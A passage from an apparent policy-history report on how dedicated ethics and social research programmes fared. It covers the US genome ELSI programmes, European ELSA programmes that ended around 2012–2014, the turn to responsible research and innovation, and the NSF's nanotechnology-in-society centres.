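| 2013 (request) | 0 | 188.1 |

The Department of Energy's *FY 2012 Congressional Budget* states that "the standalone ELSI activity at DOE is complete". The official reason was that the department had completed its ELSI research and thought each of its programmes could best deal with the social effects of its own work.

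The Department of Energy later made a smaller commitment. In its *FY 2013 Congressional Budget*, managers planned to direct 5% of the money for synthetic biology and biological design to ethical, legal and social research. The money for those two fields was part of a $67.3 million budget line, so the 5% share could not have exceeded about $3.4 million and was probably much less. Like the original 3%, it was a promise by managers.

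In December 2025 the Department of Energy's page on the old programme, *Ethical, Legal and Social Issues (ELSI)*, was still online. It described the programme in the present tense and gave the 2007 call as the most recent.

### Whether the law made the difference

The department may have closed its ELSI programme because its own mission had changed. The programme had begun with questions about insurance, employment and the privacy of genetic information, which have little to do with turning grass into ethanol. The department was also giving up other work on human health. Its 2012 budget request ended funding for an artificial retina project, and it was moving its research on radioactive tracers from medicine to plants and microbes. NHGRI, by contrast, kept working on human genes, and each new genetic test raised more questions for ELSI researchers.

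The timing does not fit this explanation very well, though. The programme had already switched to the department's new subjects by 2007, and it received $5 million a year for some time afterwards. The plan to spend 5% of synthetic biology funding on similar questions also suggests that the department still thought such questions needed study. The department was not short of money for genomics either, since its genomics budget grew by 11% between 2010 and 2012.

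The change of mission gave managers at the Department of Energy a reason to close the programme, and they could do it through an ordinary budget request because no law set a minimum for its funding. NHGRI's director, by contrast, would have needed Congress to change the law, or would have had to certify that too few proposals qualified. Several European genome ethics programmes also ended between 2012 and 2014, so the Department of Energy was not alone in deciding that the subject no longer needed its own programme.

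The NIH programme had its own critics, and might have been vulnerable without the law. NHGRI's *ELSI Assessment Panel (EAP) Report* (2008), a harsh review by an outside panel led by Harold Shapiro of Princeton University, found that the programme had never had a clear definition of its task, had little contact with related work elsewhere in NIH, and lacked an effective advisory process. It also reported a breakdown in communication between the programme's staff and the institute's leaders. Managers looking for savings could have used such a review to justify a cut, but the panel recommended new leadership and clearer priorities, and the law kept the money in place while NHGRI reorganised.

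The law probably affected the size of the NIH programme more than its existence. NIH had reached 5% two years before Congress required it, and an institute devoted to human genetics would have found it awkward to fund no ethics research. Without the law, NHGRI might have kept a programme at 2% or 3%. Two cases are too few to settle the question, especially as the programmes also differed in staff and subject.

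### Fixed-term centres under a permanent floor

NHGRI used part of its ELSI money to create fixed-term centres. In 2004 NHGRI, the Department of Energy and another NIH institute funded the first four Centers of Excellence in ELSI Research, which were meant to produce findings and turn them into policy and practice.

Because NHGRI kept its total ELSI spending close to 5%, the money for the centres came from individual projects. By 2007 the centres received almost 36% of the budget, and three standard types of grant for individual researchers had fallen from almost 90% of awards in 2003 to just under 60%. Shapiro's panel thought this left too little for researchers with their own ideas. It recommended that NHGRI renew each centre only once, for a maximum of ten years, and spend the freed money on new ones.

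A time limit like this does less damage when the law sets a minimum for spending. When a centre closes, its staff may lose their jobs, but NHGRI still has to spend the 5% on ELSI proposals, so the money stays in the field.

In 2020 NHGRI continued funding three centres. One at the University of Oklahoma studies genomic research with American Indian and Alaska Native communities, one at Vanderbilt works on genetic privacy, and one at the University of Utah works on population screening. By 2023 funding had shifted back towards individual researchers, whose projects received 60% of the ELSI budget. The centres, an online resource called ELSIhub and the field's biennial congress together received 22%.

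### The 1996 dispute over independence

Critics of the NIH programme say that it kept its funding but lost its independence. Their main evidence is what happened to the working group that NIH and the Department of Energy set up in 1989.

The group had at times behaved like an independent commission, running task forces on privacy and insurance and taking positions on policy. In 1994 a book called *The Bell Curve* made claims about racial differences in intelligence test scores, and the group decided to publish a statement on the book's errors and to fund work on the social effects of behavioural genetics. Collins and his staff objected that the genome project had nothing to do with race or behavioural genetics and, according to Karabin and colleagues, delayed the statement and vetoed a planned anthology on the subject. They had also limited the group's budget and number of meetings, and had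 added a genome scientist as a voting member whom the group had neither nominated nor elected.

Lori Andrews, who had become chair in 1995, resigned in February 1996 over this interference. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy" because it was not a free-standing commission. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, argued that the group should be independent of the genome centre. He also thought it absurd to give 95% of the money to science and 5% to its social consequences, and suggested splitting it equally.

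Andrews also made a more serious accusation. She said that in one funding round, all but one of the funded ELSI projects concerned the two genes that Collins's own research group was studying. If she was right, Collins, who headed the genome centre, had a scientific interest in nearly every project the ethics programme funded in that round. The claim relies on the account of someone who had left in protest, but the grant records could confirm or refute it.

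In April 1996 Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy, Ari Patrinos, appointed a committee to review the programme. In December it reported that the working group's mandate was "too broad to be satisfied by any single body". It proposed that one committee oversee grants and another, in the office of the US health secretary, advise on policy. The remaining members of the working group resigned, and by 1997 its work had ended. One person involved told Karabin and colleagues that the genome centre's leaders had "managed to kill the working group" because they wanted control of the legislative agenda.

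Later advisory groups had a narrower job, reviewing NHGRI's past grants and suggesting priorities for new ones. In 2003 one of them wrote that NHGRI, as a research funder, had "no mandate to oversee the development of policies".

The 5% floor could not have saved the working group, because the law protects money for "reviewing and funding proposals", meaning the programme's grants. The group's policy work relied on administrative money, which Congress had left managers free to cut. The grants continue, but the group ended less than four years after the law passed.

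### Where the policy work went

Dolan and colleagues offer another interpretation of these events, in which the review moved the policy work to bodies better placed to do it. In 1998 the health secretary chartered an advisory committee on genetic testing. A successor with a wider remit, covering genetics, health and society, ran until 2011. These committees advised a member of the cabinet, whereas the working group had answered to two research programmes.

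People had argued for such a change before Andrews and Collins fell out. In 1992 a House of Representatives committee recommended a separate advisory commission, arguing that the ELSI programmes mainly supported academic research. There was therefore a reasonable case for the reorganisation, whatever Collins's motives, which Dolan and colleagues leave readers to judge. They also concede that few of the bodies that took over the policy work were truly independent of NIH's priorities.

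Gene patents provide the best evidence that ELSI research still influenced policy after 1996. Researchers had studied how patents could limit genetic research and patients' access to tests. Their findings informed a report by the health secretary's committee, and that report was part of the evidence in a case against Myriad Genetics, which held patents on human genes. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent naturally occurring genes, although patent practice had generally allowed it until then.

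The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 shows that the programme had influence, but it is harder to use as a reply to the critics because part of the credit belongs to the working group that NHGRI's leaders are accused of ending. The group's insurance task force passed its recommendations to the White House in 1992, and they went into President Clinton's health care bill, which failed. A 1996 health insurance law then stopped insurers from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing condition when the person was not ill, and an executive order later protected federal employees. The 2008 law extended this line of policy, which the working group had helped to start. NHGRI claims only that ELSI scholarship "contributed momentum" to the law, which is a fair description.

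### Ethics research inside clinical studies

After the working group closed, NHGRI increasingly placed ELSI researchers inside large scientific studies, an arrangement known as embedded ELSI. Karabin and colleagues also criticise this arrangement, arguing that it made the researchers useful to genome scientists and limited the questions they could ask.

Their main example is a $30 million study of screening for hereditary haemochromatosis, a condition in which the body stores too much iron. It ran from 2000 to 2006. Doctors already had a simple treatment, so many geneticists expected the condition to show how well genetic screening could work. NIH's call for proposals specified the ethical questions, the survey method, and when in the study researchers would ask the questions. The surveys covered whether people found screening acceptable, whether they had suffered discrimination, and how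 the results affected their families. They left out people who might have refused screening, and the researchers had no way to ask whether the study should go ahead at all.

Even so, expert bodies advised against screening the general population after the study, which was not what supporters of screening had hoped for. They did so because the health benefits were uncertain and concerns remained about cost, insurance and the effects of receiving results. The embedded researchers contributed to that advice. Researchers who study narrow questions can still reach unwelcome findings, though they do not examine the purpose of the study.

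Embedded work received $0.7 million in 2023, or 3% of the ELSI budget. That figure understates its importance if the large studies also pay ethics staff from their own funds, but it shows that NHGRI has not turned the whole programme into a service for genome scientists. Most of the budget goes to projects that researchers propose themselves.

Those researchers may still avoid awkward subjects. A review in 2000 found few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic studies among the grants, and suggested that NIH's standard grant format might be the reason. Shapiro's panel heard in 2008 that lawyers and philosophers felt they should look elsewhere for money. Dolan and colleagues suspect that the programme may have gaps in research critical of genome science, since NHGRI's main aim is to bring genomics into medical care. They call for an updated review of the grants to find out.

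### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The programme's latest difficulties concern the staff and systems around its grants, neither of which the 5% rule protects. In NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (18 May 2026), the outside experts who advise on ELSI research reported that they had met only twice since their previous annual report, though they usually meet every quarter.

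At the first meeting, in September 2025, NHGRI staff told the advisers that the institute had lost its communications staff, could not update its website and did not know whether it would keep the site. The advisers suggested reaching researchers through professional societies' mailing lists, more frequent emails, informal "office hours" and journal articles. They also discussed an analysis of more than 600 projects that the programme had funded over 35 years, work that will remain available whatever happens to the institute.

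The second meeting, in January 2026, was mainly about policy. The advisers wanted NIH to define its terms so that researchers could follow the administration's priorities. Without clear guidance, universities were treating research on health disparities (differences in health between social groups) differently. The advisers asked whether NIH would appoint new members to NHGRI's advisory council. They also wanted help for trainees in finding jobs, including some that did not depend on federal money. Shapiro's panel had called the ELSI budget the largest source of openly competitive public funding for this kind of research, so young researchers who lose confidence in it have few comparable places to apply.

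The advisers considered it "imperative" for NHGRI to tell researchers that it valued ELSI work and still had money for it. If researchers assumed the programme was ending and stopped applying, the legal exception for years with too few suitable proposals could allow spending to fall below 5%. The advisers did not report any shortage of applications.

On the same day, the council considered a plan to continue the grants. NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) proposes only minor changes to the existing calls, mostly to simplify and clarify the wording. It invites every other NIH institute to take part. Exploratory projects would last one to three years and larger ones up to five, so some of the research could continue into the 2030s.

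## European genome ethics programmes that ended between 2012 and 2014

European funders began paying for large programmes of social research on genomics around 2002. Most of the programmes used the label ELSA (ethical, legal and social aspects), which the European Union had introduced in 1994 as a counterpart to the American ELSI. In *Adapt or perish?* (2014), the Dutch scholars Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij call the decade from 2002 to 2012 the golden years of this approach. By the time their article appeared, Britain's programme had closed, Norway's was in its last year and the main Dutch centre was about to run out of money. Research on genes continued, increasingly under newer names such as synthetic biology and personalised medicine.

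Each of the three programmes relied on one main funder for a limited period. What survived depended largely on what the researchers had built outside the programme before it closed and how willing they were to describe their work differently.

### The last months of Britain's Genomics Network

The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a public funder of social science in Britain, launched its Genomics Network in 2002. The ESRC funded three research centres, Innogen, Egenis and Cesagen, and the Genomics Forum in Edinburgh, whose job was to bring the centres' work to scientists, policymakers and the public. All four ran on fixed-term grants. Innogen's second grant, for example, covered October 2007 to June 2013, according to ISSTI's *ESRC Centre for Social and Economic Research on Innovation in Genomics*, a project record at the University of Edinburgh.

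More than 180 people came to the network's final conference in London in spring 2013 (Progress Educational Trust, *Genomes and Societies*, 2013). The ESRC's chief executive, Paul Boyle, told them that funding the network had been a very wise choice. He promised that the council would go on supporting this kind of research, but not the network itself (Berry, *EGN Conference 2013*, 2013). The ESRC then paid for a study of the centres' influence, with three cases for each centre. The study took place in 2014 and 2015 (CRFR, *Impact evaluations of genomic centres*), too late to affect the decision about the grants.

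### What became of the four centres

The Forum closed. It existed to connect and publicise other people's research, so it had little to offer a new funder once those researchers had lost their shared grant. Steve Sturdy, its former deputy director, told the conference that it would have no role after the network ended, though he thought some of its "Forum-ness" had passed to the other centres.

Innogen, which the University of Edinburgh ran with the Open University, became the Innogen Institute. Its director, David Castle, described a gradual change, with the last ESRC-funded research continuing until March 2014. This may be why the institute's own histories give its founding date variously as 2013 and 2014. Papaioannou reports in *Research institute focuses on future of innovation in life sciences and international development* that between 2002 and 2018 Innogen received £7 million from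 the ESRC, £3 million from its universities and more than £14 million from other funders. The ESRC therefore provided less than 30% of the total. These figures include five years after the grant ended, so they overstate how independent Innogen was in 2013, but they show that it could raise money without its original funder.

The universities also gave the institute a permanent base. Under the founding document of the Innogen Institute (2019), dated November 2014, whoever holds Edinburgh's Chair of Innovation in the Life Sciences will normally be the director. If the Open University left, Edinburgh would carry on alone, subject to a review every five years. The Open University stayed, and one of its professors, Theo Papaioannou, became director in 2018. He was "very optimistic" about new fields such as automation and artificial intelligence, according to The Open University's *OU's Professor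 Theo Papaioannou appointed Director of Innogen Institute*. Innogen Institute's *About the institute* still describes a collaboration between the two universities.

Egenis, at the University of Exeter, kept its name and its director, the philosopher John Dupré, but widened its subject from genomics to the life sciences. In August 2013 the university announced that an early-career academic in the department had won a European grant of more than €1 million to study how data-intensive science would change research. This grant appears to have supported Sabina Leonelli's project on the same subject at Egenis. The centre still holds weekly seminars and hosts visiting scholars, according to Egenis' *Research culture*. The site menu on Egenis' *News* lists "Data, Knowledge and Artificial Intelligence" among the centre's four research themes.

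Cesagen had the most trouble. According to Lancaster University, it was founded in October 2002 as a joint centre with Cardiff. At the 2013 conference, its director, Ruth Chadwick, announced that the formal partnership would end that June. Cardiff would continue alone under the name Cesagene and study personalised medicine, ageing, food and epigenetics (changes in how genes work that do not alter the DNA sequence). The plan may not have lasted. Cardiff University's *Research units*, an undated list of well over a hundred groups, includes neither Cesagen nor Cesagene. This is weak evidence because such lists are often incomplete. The centre did lose its director, however. HSTalks' *Prof. Ruth Chadwick* gives 2013 as the last year of her directorship and describes her as a professor at the University of Manchester.

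Some of the expertise stayed in Cardiff after she left. Adam Hedgecoe, who had been Cesagen's associate director there, is listed as a Cardiff professor on the website of Genomics England, a government-owned company that sequences patients' genomes for the health service. His profile, *Professor Adam Hedgecoe*, describes his research on how genetic tests affect medical practice and how research ethics committees make decisions. Someone with that background can still be useful to a genome programme after his old centre closes.

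Four cases are too few to prove much about why some centres last, but Innogen and Egenis each had other funders, a subject they could broaden and a university that wanted to keep them. Cesagen lost its partner university and its director at about the same time, and the Forum had no research programme of its own to take elsewhere.

### The network's people

The network trained 89 PhD students, and the conference held a session on the network's "people legacy". Christine Knight, a senior research fellow at the Forum who was losing her job, wrote about it in *EGN Conference 2013* (Knight, 2013). She wrote that the threat of mass unemployment there had receded by then, but several of her colleagues still did not know where they would work next. She had applied for a fellowship elsewhere in the university and worried that she might be locked out of academic life.

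Four former students and fellows spoke at the session. One had gone to the University of British Columbia, one to King's College London and one to the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. The fourth had taken a post in Canada and then returned to Innogen. Knight admired their careers but noticed that all four had moved a long way for work, and she wondered how this had affected their friendships and families. Organisers choose successful people for a session like this, so the four speakers' careers are not evidence of what happened to the rest of the 89.

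Knight nevertheless credited much of the network's success to the security it had offered. Her contract had lasted five years, which she called "extremely unusual" for a researcher at her stage, and colleagues across the network had similar terms. She thought the long contracts had given people room to be creative in their research and in their work with the public. Because she knew when her contract would end, she also had time to apply for other posts and plan a summer break, though she had no guarantee of a job afterwards.

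Christine Knight seems to have found a research post. EuroStemCell's *Christine Knight* describes a researcher of that name, almost certainly the same person, as a Wellcome Trust senior research fellow at Edinburgh studying the history and culture of food, especially nutrition and dietary advice. She stayed in academic research but apparently left the social study of genomics. Counting former staff who still have university posts would therefore overstate how much of a field's capacity remains.

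### Norway's move from one programme to a share of others

The Research Council of Norway ran its ELSA programme in two periods, from 2002 to 2007 and from 2008 to 2014. By December 2012 researchers knew that there would be no third period. That month the council and a research group in Oslo held a conference to discuss what should follow, and the programme offered two years of funding for a national network of ELSA researchers. Ellen-Marie Forsberg analyses the discussions in *Institutionalising ELSA in the moment of breakdown?* (2014). She helped to organise the conference and belonged to the network, so she had a stake in its survival, as she acknowledges.

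From 2014, researchers who wanted council money for ELSA projects had to apply mainly to two large technology programmes or to general programmes for the humanities and social sciences. The technology programmes, NANO2021 and BIOTEK2021, spent between 2% and 5% of their budgets on ELSA research. In millions of Norwegian kroner a year, that comes to:

| Programme | Budget | 2% share | 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
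| NANO2021 | 92 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| BIOTEK2021 | 213 | 4.3 | 10.7 |
| Both | 305 | 6.1 | 15.3 |

The two ends of the range differ by more than NOK 9 million a year, and programmes whose main interest was technology decided where in that range their funding would fall. Both programmes were already funding ELSA research before the dedicated programme closed, so unless they raised their contributions, its closure was a net loss to the field.

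The humanities programme SAMKUL, which studied the cultural assumptions behind social change, could make up some of the difference. It had NOK 350 million for 2011 to 2013, and ELSA-related research was one of its seven themes. An equal split between the themes would have provided ELSA research with almost NOK 17 million a year, more than the two technology programmes did together, but Forsberg does not indicate that the council divided the money equally. ELSA researchers would also have had to compete in SAMKUL with people who had no interest in biotechnology.

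Moving into technology programmes changed ELSA research as well as its budget. The council increasingly favoured "integrated projects", in which social scientists and philosophers work alongside natural scientists, in response to critics who had dismissed earlier ELSA research as an add-on with no effect on the science. Forsberg worried that natural scientists might set the questions and treat the ELSA part as an extra, and that managers might fund ethics research one project at a time without maintaining the field. A biotechnology programme that needs an ethicist for its current project has little reason to train the ethicists others will need in ten years.

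### Why a well-funded field may not be an institution

Twelve years of funding gave Norway a group of ELSA researchers, but Forsberg argues that it did not create an ELSA institution. In the theory she uses, an institution is a set of practices that people largely take for granted and continue without anyone enforcing them, with a shared understanding that "this is the way we do it here".

Norway's ELSA researchers had no such understanding, and throughout both funding periods they disagreed over how to divide money between applied ethics and science and technology studies, which examines how science works as a social activity. They also disagreed over the balance between theory and fieldwork, and over whether to favour integrated projects. It was hard to say who belonged to the field, so the organisers decided whom to invite in 2012 by combining their own knowledge of it with the council's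 list of people who had led funded projects. Apart from a broad interest in technology and society, these researchers mainly shared a source of grants, which was about to end.

To work out what the new network would need, Forsberg turned to the sociologist Mark Suchman, who studied how organisations gain and lose legitimacy. Suchman defined legitimacy as a general perception that what an organisation does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate". In his account, an organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when the people it deals with think it serves their interests, moral legitimacy when they think it does the right thing, and cognitive legitimacy when they take its existence for granted, or at least understand what it is for.

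Forsberg expected pragmatic legitimacy to be the easiest for ELSA researchers to win. Since the Human Genome Project, funders had found that they could show social responsibility when backing a controversial technology by spending a small sum on ethics. But she warned that if improving the funder's reputation was the main reason to pay for ELSA research, it would be hard to justify keeping the field at all.

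The moral legitimacy of ELSA research was less certain. Many ELSA researchers, especially in ethics, saw their work as serving the public good, and outsiders could easily agree. Yet work that crosses disciplines can look weak to specialists in each. A philosopher who spends three years on a nanotechnology project may produce little that a philosophy department would consider good philosophy. Forsberg thought the research council would mind this less than the natural scientists and the researchers' own departments would.

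She considered cognitive legitimacy the hardest to achieve. A laboratory head deciding whether to include an ELSA researcher wants to know what that person will do, and ELSA researchers could not agree on this. Presenting the field's variety as flexibility would not tell the laboratory head what to expect. One speaker at the conference complained that ELSA had suffered from attacks by its own members.

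Forsberg advised ELSA researchers to choose allies who already liked their work, adapt to what funders wanted, and try to change what funders wanted. For example, they could publish a catalogue of their skills for scientists looking for partners, and press the technology programmes to pay for projects that ELSA researchers designed themselves. She saw a problem with choosing friendly allies, because the scientists most hostile to ELSA research probably need it most.

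She based her analysis on the minutes of one conference and wrote it before the programme closed. If the network failed, she expected the stronger local centres to continue and everyone else to move into neighbouring fields. She did not think this would be a dramatic loss, and specialists in law or ethics might even have more influence because scientists would find them easier to understand. Her forecast broadly matched what happened in Britain, where the network disappeared, two university centres continued, and people such as Knight moved to other subjects.

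### The Dutch earmark and the Centre for Society and Genomics

The Netherlands tied its social research more closely to genomics than Britain did. The original earmark was 4% of the budget of the Netherlands Genomics Initiative, the national programme, though Zwart and colleagues put the share at 5%. They also report that the Centre for Society and Genomics, founded in 2004, had €25 million for research, communication and education. Even 5% of the €189 million that the government provided in 2001 is less than €10 million, so the centre must have drawn on later rounds of genomics funding or other sources.

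The centre ran about 50 projects with the initiative's 15 other centres, and nearly all involved working with genome scientists. Zwart and his co-authors call this "proximity" and consider it the most controversial feature of ELSA research. They defend it by arguing that a critic who knows the laboratory well makes more accurate and useful criticisms. Ideally, the scientists also see drafts and can respond to them. The danger is that scientists come to decide which problems the ethicists study.

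Proximity also made the centre dependent on the genomics programme. By its last years it called itself the Centre for Society and the Life Sciences, a broader name like those the British centres chose, but in 2014 its funding was still about to expire.

By then, the Dutch research council was running a programme for socially responsible innovation (MVI, in its Dutch initials). It funded projects in partnership with private companies and supported a government policy of strengthening the leading sectors of the Dutch economy. Its most recent call for proposals restricted the subjects researchers could study and listed the issues they had to address for each one. The Dutch government still paid for research on technology and society, but ELSA researchers now needed an industrial partner and a research question that fit the call.

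### How ELSA became RRI

MVI was the Dutch version of responsible research and innovation (RRI), a label the European Commission was promoting for Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that began in 2014. René von Schomberg, a Commission official trained in philosophy, defined RRI as an open process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another. Its purpose was to make innovations and "marketable products" ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

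Zwart and colleagues argue that ELSA researchers could survive by adopting the RRI label, but that doing so would have drawbacks. An expert report for the Commission described RRI as anticipating problems early, including many kinds of people, reflecting on one's own assumptions and changing course in response to public values. ELSA researchers had been trying to do all of this for a decade. According to the article, the new element was RRI's purpose, which was to help European companies turn research into products, create jobs and compete with the rest of the world.

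The field had changed its name to suit funders before. When European funding agencies replaced the name ELSI with ELSA, researchers could distance themselves from the complaint that ELSI work was too supportive of genomics. During ELSA's best years, bioethicists, philosophers of science and technology assessors also adopted the new label, some by conviction and some because grants required it. Changing a label takes little effort and keeps researchers employed, but Zwart and his co-authors warn that it makes some questions easier to ask and others harder. A researcher who helps a company develop a product shares responsibility for it, and will find it awkward to ask whether anyone should make it at all.

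The MVI programme is the best evidence in *Adapt or perish?*, since its calls restricted both partners and research questions. Innogen's later history gives some support from another country. After 2014, its mission was to support innovation that is "profitable, safe and societally useful" and contributes to economic growth. But innovation had been in Innogen's full name since 2002, so the loss of its ESRC grant may have strengthened an existing interest in business rather than created one. *Adapt or perish?* compares definitions and policy documents, not research projects, so it shows what funders asked for more clearly than what researchers did with the money.

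RRI could also reduce protected funding. The expert report suggested applying RRI criteria across all EU research programmes without reserving new money for the subject. Such a criterion reaches far more scientists than reserved funding does, but an applicant may be able to satisfy it with a few paragraphs and without employing an ethicist. The US Department of Energy had made a similar argument when it closed its programme.

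### Whether RRI widened the work

Supporters of RRI thought ELSA had been too narrow. Von Schomberg said that ELSA researchers treated ethics as a constraint on technology, whereas RRI began with the good that people wanted a technology to do. RRI would also cover innovation from research through production and distribution, and use ethics in design, for example by building privacy into a product from the start. Its goals, which he took from the EU's treaties, included social progress and environmental protection as well as a competitive economy.

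Several contributors to the debate shared some of this enthusiasm. *ELSA and RRI* (Forsberg 2015) introduces a collection of articles that grew out of the Oslo conference. In that collection, Oftedal welcomed RRI because it gave philosophers of science a larger role than ELSA had, and Arie Rip treated it as a sign of a wider change in how scientists and the rest of society divide moral responsibility. Myskja and colleagues disagreed, arguing that ELSA research had long been as varied and practical as its critics wanted and did not need replacing.

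Even Zwart and colleagues accept part of the case for RRI. They call von Schomberg's account of ELSA a caricature, but they concede that the field had a reputation for concentrating on health risks and patients' autonomy while neglecting industry, farming and the environment. ELSA researchers had also preferred small case studies to questions about the economy as a whole. Zwart and colleagues expected RRI to bring in experts on how companies innovate and to raise the question of what kind of economy people want.

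The two views are compatible, because RRI could broaden the range of subjects while making researchers more dependent on companies and less free to criticise them. Some researchers at the Oslo conference also worried that RRI was part of a general move from regulation to voluntary measures, at a time when multinational companies were gaining power. A researcher funded under RRI could in principle study that trend, but only with a grant that did not require a company's cooperation.

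Egenis continued, and now describes its subject as the philosophical, historical and social study of the life sciences, without mentioning ELSA or RRI. Philosophy, history and sociology have their own departments, journals and funders, which did not depend on the genomics boom.

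## Nanotechnology: the social research centres closed while safety research continued

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) has funded both safety research and social research since its early years, so nanotechnology allows a comparison between the two that fusion and genomics do not. The NNI's two university centres for social research closed in 2016, when their grants ran out. Safety research was still continuing in 2026, although the federal government spent less than half as much on it in 2024 as in 2013.

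### What the 2003 act required

President Clinton proposed the NNI in his budget for fiscal 2001, and Congress gave eight agencies $464 million for nanotechnology that year. By 2010 the total had reached $1.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). The initiative has never had its own budget. Each agency decides how much to spend on nanotechnology, and officials add up the amounts afterwards. A percentage set-aside would therefore be harder to run than in genomics, where one institute receives one appropriation and can reserve 5% of it.

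In 2003 Congress gave the work a legal basis in the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which passed the House 405 to 19 and the Senate unanimously. The act directs the government to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns while nanotechnology is still developing. One concern it names is the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". A House Science Committee hearing in April 2003, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, may have influenced that clause. Its witnesses included Ray Kurzweil, an AI pioneer and author of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

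The act required a research programme on these concerns. It also required officials to have the large nanotechnology research centres do some of this work, combine social research with laboratory research "insofar as possible", and hold public discussions such as citizens' panels. It called for a national centre to study the social, ethical, environmental and legal effects of nanotechnology, and for a yearly report to Congress on each agency's spending on these activities.

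The act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies but reserved none of it for social or safety research, so nanotechnology never had the legal minimum that protected funding for genome ethics research. The five agencies did not include NIH or the federal worker-safety institute, which both became important funders of nanotechnology safety research.

Critics noticed the subject's low priority. Andrew Maynard, a nanotechnology safety scientist, pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that social concerns came tenth in the act's list of 11 activities (Maynard, 2008). Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, argued that Congress had left a tension unresolved by asking agencies both to bring nanotechnology into use quickly and to let social concerns influence its development.

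Some advocates wanted a fixed percentage of NNI money for safety research, or a separate agency to run it. In 2008 the president's science advisers called these proposals "misguided", because they might draw money away from other research on both useful applications and risks. The advisers also concluded that nanotechnology raised no ethical concerns that other technologies did not. That year the House voted 407 to 6 for a bill to amend the 2003 act, and in 2009 it passed a nearly identical one, but the Senate acted on neither. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Ethical Evaluations of Nanotechnology* described the 2009 bill as a way to strengthen research on risks and ethics. In it, the project's director, David Rejeski, complained that policymakers generally marginalised ethics or "outsourced" it to social scientists.

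### Two centres for nanotechnology in society

The National Science Foundation (NSF) had planned a single social research centre, but in 2005 it divided the money among four universities. Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology* (2006) gives the amounts for the first five years.

| University | Grant, $ million | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona State | 6.2 | Center for Nanotechnology in Society |
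| California, Santa Barbara | 5.0 | Center for Nanotechnology in Society |
| Harvard | 1.7 | Database of nanotechnology researchers, patents and organisations |
| South Carolina | 1.4 | Study of images in communication about nanotechnology |
| Total | 14.3 | |

This came to about $2.9 million a year, or 0.2% of what federal agencies spent on nanotechnology in 2006. Officials counted the network as the national centre that the 2003 act called for. According to the Congressional Research Service, no other agency took part in the two main centres, so social research depended on one funder from the start.

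David Guston, a political scientist, directed the Arizona centre. He wanted to develop what he called anticipatory governance, which means preparing for several possible futures while people can still influence a technology. The centre trained researchers at an annual winter school, held public discussions, and placed social scientists in laboratories to raise questions during the research.

Erik Fisher, one of the Arizona researchers, had tried this laboratory method with Roop Mahajan, an engineer. Fisher wanted to make scientists aware that they could decide differently, without pressing them to do so. According to *Nanotechnology and society*, a web page about the experiment, his presence did not hamper the research, and one researcher changed several decisions as a result. The experiment took place in one academic laboratory and does not show that the method would work in a company with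 a product to launch.

The anthropologist Barbara Herr Harthorn directed the Santa Barbara centre and led its research on how people see risk. The sociologist Richard Appelbaum led a group on nanotechnology and the world economy, and the historian Patrick McCray led one on the people and ideas behind the field. *A Distinguished Record of Accomplishment*, UCSB's article on the centre's closure, describes public discussions that Harthorn's group held about using nanotechnology for health and human enhancement. Participants cared more about who would get the benefits, who would bear the risks, and whether there would be a fair way to deal with problems than about the medical risks the researchers had expected them to worry about.

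The Santa Barbara researchers also found that representatives of the nanomaterials industry thought engineered nanomaterials were fairly risky but distinguished little between types, and that they strongly disliked regulation. The centre concluded that these attitudes put workers at significant risk and that immediate regulation was probably needed because voluntary measures were not enough. Toxicology tests could have measured the hazard of each material, but they would not have shown how little the industry distinguished between them.

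### How much of a network the Arizona centre built

Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *Research Network Emergence*, examined whether the Arizona centre had helped to turn scattered scholars into a research community. They found 1,760 relevant social science and humanities papers on nanotechnology in two large citation databases. They linked 292 of these to the centre, including papers by people who had used its data or ideas without receiving its funding.

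The centre's papers received 14% of all citations to the 1,760 papers. Youtie and colleagues considered this almost a third more than the centre's share of papers would predict, and they gave that share as "more than 10%". But by their own count the centre produced 292 of the papers, or 17%, which would make its papers slightly less cited than average. They may have used a different count for the comparison. The published numbers show that the centre produced a lot of research, but not that its papers had unusual influence.

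The evidence on collaboration is better. Among the 467 authors with at least two papers, the centre's senior members had an average of 7.3 co-authors, compared with 2.0 for authors outside the centre. They also linked people who were otherwise unconnected. But only about 0.5% of possible pairs of authors had written together. Youtie and colleagues call the network a "loose configuration" in which most researchers belonged to no sub-community. A field that relies on a few senior people at one centre to connect its researchers is likely to suffer when that centre closes.

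Citations also miss some kinds of influence. People who had taken part in the centre's activities reported in a survey that they had learned more from its concepts than from its methods. One environmental scientist described studying nanoparticles in consumer products because they mattered to the public. The resulting paper, which named products that children were likely to eat, did not cite the centre.

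The Arizona centre's NSF grant paid for this study, and two of its four authors worked at Arizona State, so it is partly a self-assessment. The data stop in March 2013, more than three years before the funding ended, so they cover the network only while the centre was still paying for workshops and training. A new search of the same databases for papers published after 2016 would help show how much of the network lasted.

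### The end of the grants in 2016

The NSF renewed both centres, and their funding lasted until August 2016, a year longer than its original plan allowed. They closed because their fixed-term grants ended, not because of a sudden cut. The NSF could have held a competition for a new social research centre, but accounts of the closures mention only successors within the universities.

The Arizona centre had the more substantial successors. NISE Net, a network of science museums that had worked with the centre since 2005, reports that Guston became founding director of the School for the Future of Innovation in Society. Jamey Wetmore and Ira Bennett, who had run the centre's outreach and education, became co-directors of a new Center for Engagement and Training in Science and Society. A university school can teach students and apply for grants on any technology, so it depends much less on continued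 interest in nanotechnology. The museums also kept exhibits and guides they had developed with the centre.

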